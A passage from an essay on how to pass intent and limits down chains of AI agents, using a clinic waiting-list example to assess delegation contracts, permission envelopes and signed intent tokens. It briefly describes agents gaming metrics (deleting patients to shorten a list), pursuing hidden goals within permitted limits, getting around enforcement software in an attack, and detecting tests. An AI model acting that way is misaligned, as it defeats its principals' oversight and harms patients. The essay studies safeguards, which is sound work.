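But a purpose can also mislead a delegate. An AI agent that knew only that the director wanted a good inspection might delete patients to make the list look short. The director would do better to explain that patients are waiting too long and that inspectors will check whether waits have improved. The manual itself makes a subordinate's freedom depend on competence, trust and acceptable risk, and recommends tighter control when several units must coordinate closely.

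Briefing back doesn't guarantee understanding either. The company commanders in Shattuck and Woods's study briefed their superiors and still often missed the intent when something unexpected happened. A subordinate can explain a plan perfectly without knowing what to do when it fails. The director could have asked the manager what he would do if two doctors resigned. His answer might have shown her that he would give up on the target without telling her.

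### If the manager could inherit her intention

This advice would change little if Roth and Story are right that the manager can act directly on the director's intention. He would still need to know what she had decided. He would also need to know her reasons, because he can't use reasons he has never heard to choose between evenings and Saturdays, even if he is entitled to act for them.

The two accounts differ mainly in what the director should listen for when her delegate briefs her. If he has to make up his own mind, she needs to find out whether he both understands and accepts the target. If he can simply adopt her decision, she needs to know what would make him reconsider it. A careful director would ask about both, since she can't tell from his rosters which account is true of him.

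An exact copy of an AI agent would already know what the original knew, so it would need less briefing, and asking it to explain that knowledge back would reveal little about the hand-over.

### Tasks that somebody can check

Tomašev and colleagues propose that in intelligent delegation, the principal and delegate agree on a contract before work begins. The contract would set out the delegate's role, its resources, how often it must report and how the principal will check the result. It would also protect the delegate, for example by compensating it if the principal cancels the task.

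They add a rule called contract-first decomposition, under which a principal may delegate a task only if somebody can check the result precisely. If nobody can, the principal has to keep dividing the task until each piece is checkable. This would expose failures early, but it favours goals that are easy to measure. The scheduling agent can easily check whether the second AI agent has sent 60 messages, but not whether a patient misunderstood one and gave up an appointment she needed. Dividing the work further wouldn't help with that, and might leave each agent knowing less about what the messages were for.

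Tomašev and colleagues also want delegates to question some instructions. They borrow the term "zone of indifference" for the range of instructions that a delegate carries out without thinking them over. An AI agent should step outside this zone when a request breaks no rule but is ambiguous in context, and challenge the principal or ask a person to confirm. Without some idea of the request's purpose, the agent may not see that anything is wrong. Someone could also divide a harmful project into pieces that each look harmless, and agents that know only their own piece would have trouble noticing.

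Passing on more context can expose private information, however, and agents that ask too many questions will train people to approve everything without reading it. Tomašev and colleagues therefore recommend interrupting people mainly when the situation is uncertain or unexpected, and requiring confirmation before any irreversible action.

For longer chains, they propose that each agent check the work of the agent directly below it and sign a report. The second AI agent would report to the scheduling agent, which would check the work and pass a signed report to the manager along with its own results. The manager would then have to judge whether the scheduling agent was good at checking. They suggest having a trusted third party certify that ability.

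They also propose "liability firebreaks", points in a chain where an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down or stop and ask the human principal for fresh authority before continuing. An AI agent has no money of its own, so in practice a company would have to accept the liability. Stopping to ask seems more useful for preserving intent, because it gives the manager a chance to explain what he wants before another agent gets involved.

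Finally, agents would pass on permissions as Delegation Capability Tokens, credentials that each holder can restrict further but not expand. For example, a token might let an agent read one folder and change nothing. A similar rule in Xu and colleagues' tests stopped every forbidden action but also blocked many necessary ones, so principals would need a quick way to restore permissions removed by mistake. Tomašev and colleagues don't report any tests of their own.

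### The delegation envelope

Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, describe how to turn a vague request into limits that software can apply. They call this intent compilation. It produces four "contracts", which specify what the task is, what information the agent may rely on, what methods it may use and what it has the authority to do. Together these define a delegation envelope, the set of actions an agent may take without asking:

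$$D_t(K_t) = \{a \in A_t : \sigma_t(a) \wedge \epsilon_t(a) \wedge \pi_t(a) \wedge \iota_t(a)\}$$

Here $A_t$ is the set of actions available at time $t$ and $K_t$ stands for the four contracts. An action $a$ is in the envelope only if it fits the task ($\sigma$), rests on acceptable information ($\epsilon$), uses a permitted method ($\pi$) and falls within the agent's authority ($\iota$).

Suppose the manager has asked the scheduling agent to fill the evening sessions from the current waiting list, using the clinic's booking system.

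| Proposed action | Task | Information | Method | Authority | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book the longest-waiting non-urgent patient | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Go ahead |
| Fill the session with people who aren't on the list | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Ask what the session is for |
| Book from last month's list | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Get the current list |
| Edit the appointments database directly | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Use the booking system |
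| Add another evening and pay overtime | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Ask the manager |

The last column follows Armesto and Kolb's advice that an agent should respond to whichever condition has failed. More reasoning won't make last month's list current or give the agent authority to spend money.

They also say that an agent should ask when an action is at the boundary of the envelope. In their example, a travel agent may rebook a flight without asking if the fare rises by no more than 200, but it should ask about an increase close to that limit. The formula doesn't define "close", because an action is either in the set or not, so designers would have to decide how wide the margin should be.

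In practice, an agent will often be unsure whether an action meets all four conditions. A second version of the formula therefore requires a minimum probability, which rises with the severity of the action, $R(a)$:

$$\Pr\big[\sigma_t(a) \wedge \epsilon_t(a) \wedge \pi_t(a) \wedge \iota_t(a)\big] \ge \alpha(R(a))$$

Suppose the agent is 98% sure of each condition, and these judgements are independent. The probability that all four hold is $0.98^4$, or about 92%. If the clinic required 90% confidence to send a reminder and 99% to cancel an appointment, the agent could send the reminder but not cancel the appointment. The calculation depends on the agent's estimates being accurate, and Tomašev and colleagues warn that current models tend to be overconfident.

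Checking actions one at a time isn't enough, because permitted steps can add up to something forbidden. Armesto and Kolb give the example of an organisation that lets a person draft payment instructions and approve payments, but not do both for the same payment. Similarly, the clinic might require one agent to record a patient's refusal and another to remove her from the list.

An envelope doesn't give an agent a goal. An agent could stay within it by booking nobody all week, or by always choosing the permitted action that made the statistics look best. The envelope also can't include anything the principal never mentioned. Writing the contracts might have prompted the manager to ask the director about deadlines, and prompting such questions may be the most useful part of writing them. Armesto and Kolb predict that when a request leaves many details unsettled, settling them will help more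 than giving the model longer to think. They describe a way to test this but report no results.

### What a signed token proves

Several recent proposals would attach a signed record of the principal's intent to a task as it passes down the chain. Williams (2026), in *The Intent Token*, proposes a token that identifies the principal, the type of action she has authorised and the limits on it. Software checks each action against the token before letting the agent proceed. An agent that delegates part of its work must issue a new token with a narrower scope than its own.

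A valid signature shows that someone with the principal's private key approved this exact text, and that nobody has changed it since. If the key is hers and nobody has stolen it, the clinic can establish who declared what and within which limits. These facts are valuable in a dispute. The checks can also stop an action regardless of the agent's goal, even if someone has tricked the agent.

However, the part of Williams's token labelled "declared intent" does not state a purpose. In his example, it authorises orders for American shares up to a maximum value during trading hours. An investor who wanted to reduce her risk and one who wanted to gamble could both sign it.

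Haberkamp (2026), in *Intent Provenance Protocol (IPP)*, does include a description of the goal in ordinary language. For the clinic, a token might look like this:

| Field | Possible content | Can software enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Cut the list to 400 by March without delaying urgent cases | No |
| Domain | Healthcare scheduling | Yes |
| Resources | Records of non-urgent patients | Yes |
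| Numerical and time limits | Up to 20 bookings an evening, until 31 March | Yes |
| Prohibited actions | Removing patients from the list | Yes |
| Further hand-overs | One | Yes |

Haberkamp's rules require the description, but only for information. Yet she claims that the protocol can establish with "cryptographic precision" whether an action matches what a principal meant, and not merely what the principal said, though her own example suggests that it can't. A chief financial officer tells an AI assistant to move idle cash into short-term government debt, and its subagents make eleven transfers totalling $340 million. Haberkamp's sample token for a similar task limits each transfer to $50 million but sets no overall limit. The eleven transfers average about $31 million, so they could all pass even if the officer had never imagined moving so much. The protocol has an optional field for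 an overall limit, but someone has to think to fill it in.

The signature doesn't show the receiving agent's goal either. An agent can hold a valid token, stay within every limit and still pursue a goal of its own. Under Haberkamp's protocol, agents also sign a record of each action, including a statement that the action was within bounds. She says this doesn't replace an independent check. Like burden tokens, these records are evidence of authority and conduct, but not of intent.

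Haberkamp's protocol usefully requires an agent to refuse any instruction from another agent that would take it outside its token's limits, even if that other agent issued the token. Under this rule, the "GO" message that one agent posted during the Hugging Face attack would have authorised nothing. But those agents were good at getting around software, and the rule would have helped only if they couldn't get around the software enforcing it.

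Both proposals are Internet-Drafts, which are working documents of the Internet Engineering Task Force, not standards. They expire within six months and should be cited only as work in progress. Williams has a British patent application pending, and the website for Haberkamp's protocol, khsovereign's *The Cryptographic Standard for AI Agent Accountability*, describes the protocol as "patent pending". Haberkamp would require every token to carry a seal naming her as the protocol's author. Williams's evidence comes from his own research, which he describes as peer-reviewed by Grok, xAI's chatbot. A clinic would have good reason to wait before depending on either proposal.

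### Intent that has gone out of date

Tokens can help delegates follow some changes of mind. Under Haberkamp's protocol, agents check a registry before acting, by default every five seconds, and cancelling a token also cancels every token derived from it. If the director had issued the original token, she could call off the whole project without relying on the manager to pass the message on. Relaxing the target to 420 would take more work, because she would have to issue new instructions and make sure each agent received them. Williams lets a principal sign a change to an agent's limits during a task, but his token contains no target, so the new figure would have to be sent separately.

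A registry can't help if the director changes her mind and forgets to cancel. Bucci, Caballero and Karp, in *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, point out that credentials record what a delegate may do but not why, or whether the principal still wants it done. They use the term "ghost execution" for work that continues under a valid credential after its purpose has ended. For example, the second AI agent might keep asking patients whether they still wanted an appointment after the list had reached 400. They want systems to check authority whenever a delegate acts, including whether the principal can still change or withdraw it. That last check would matter if the director fell seriously ill and nobody took over her projects.

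The delegate can change as well. On a World Wide Web Consortium mailing list, a contributor called Morrow observed that an AI agent might change between receiving a token and using it, for instance through a model upgrade or because the system had condensed its earlier instructions. The token would still be valid, but the agent might interpret its limits differently. Morrow suggested recording how the agent behaved when it received the token and checking for differences before it acts. In the same thread, Hardman (2026) recommended two-way delegation, in which the delegate has to report back or get the principal to countersign certain actions. Either arrangement would give the manager a chance to notice that the agent had changed.

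### A promise from the receiving agent

All of these tokens begin with a statement by the principal. Another design, for agents in different organisations, begins with a signed promise from the agent that will do the work. It follows promise theory's principle that an agent can promise only its own behaviour, but adds controls for when a promise fails.

Suppose the scheduling agent wants a staffing company's agent to hire nurses for the evening sessions. The staffing agent promises to stay within any spending limit it receives, based on rules its own software enforces. It also lists the information it needs to keep the promise, such as the limit, the expiry date and the amount spent so far. The scheduling agent considers the staffing agent's past behaviour. If it accepts the promise, it issues a credential authorising up to £2,000 of spending by Friday. Afterwards it checks what the staffing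 agent spent and takes this into account next time.

This is closer to a military confirmation brief than the tokens are, because the principal learns something about how the delegate will act before granting any authority. But the scheduling agent can't inspect the staffing company's rules, so it has to take the promise partly on trust, and a new supplier has no track record to judge. A promise about spending also doesn't show whether the staffing agent understands that the clinic needs nurses who can assess patients, not just the cheapest nurses.

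The clinic could test for that by giving an agent some invented cases and watching what it does, much as soldiers rehearse a plan as well as describe it. Rehearsals take little effort with software, although Tomašev and colleagues cite evidence that some models can tell when they are being tested. It is also worthwhile to ask an agent what information it needs, but the agent can only ask about things it has some reason to suspect. The scheduling agent might ask for the current list, the number of rooms and the overtime budget, but it would have no reason to ask about an inspection.
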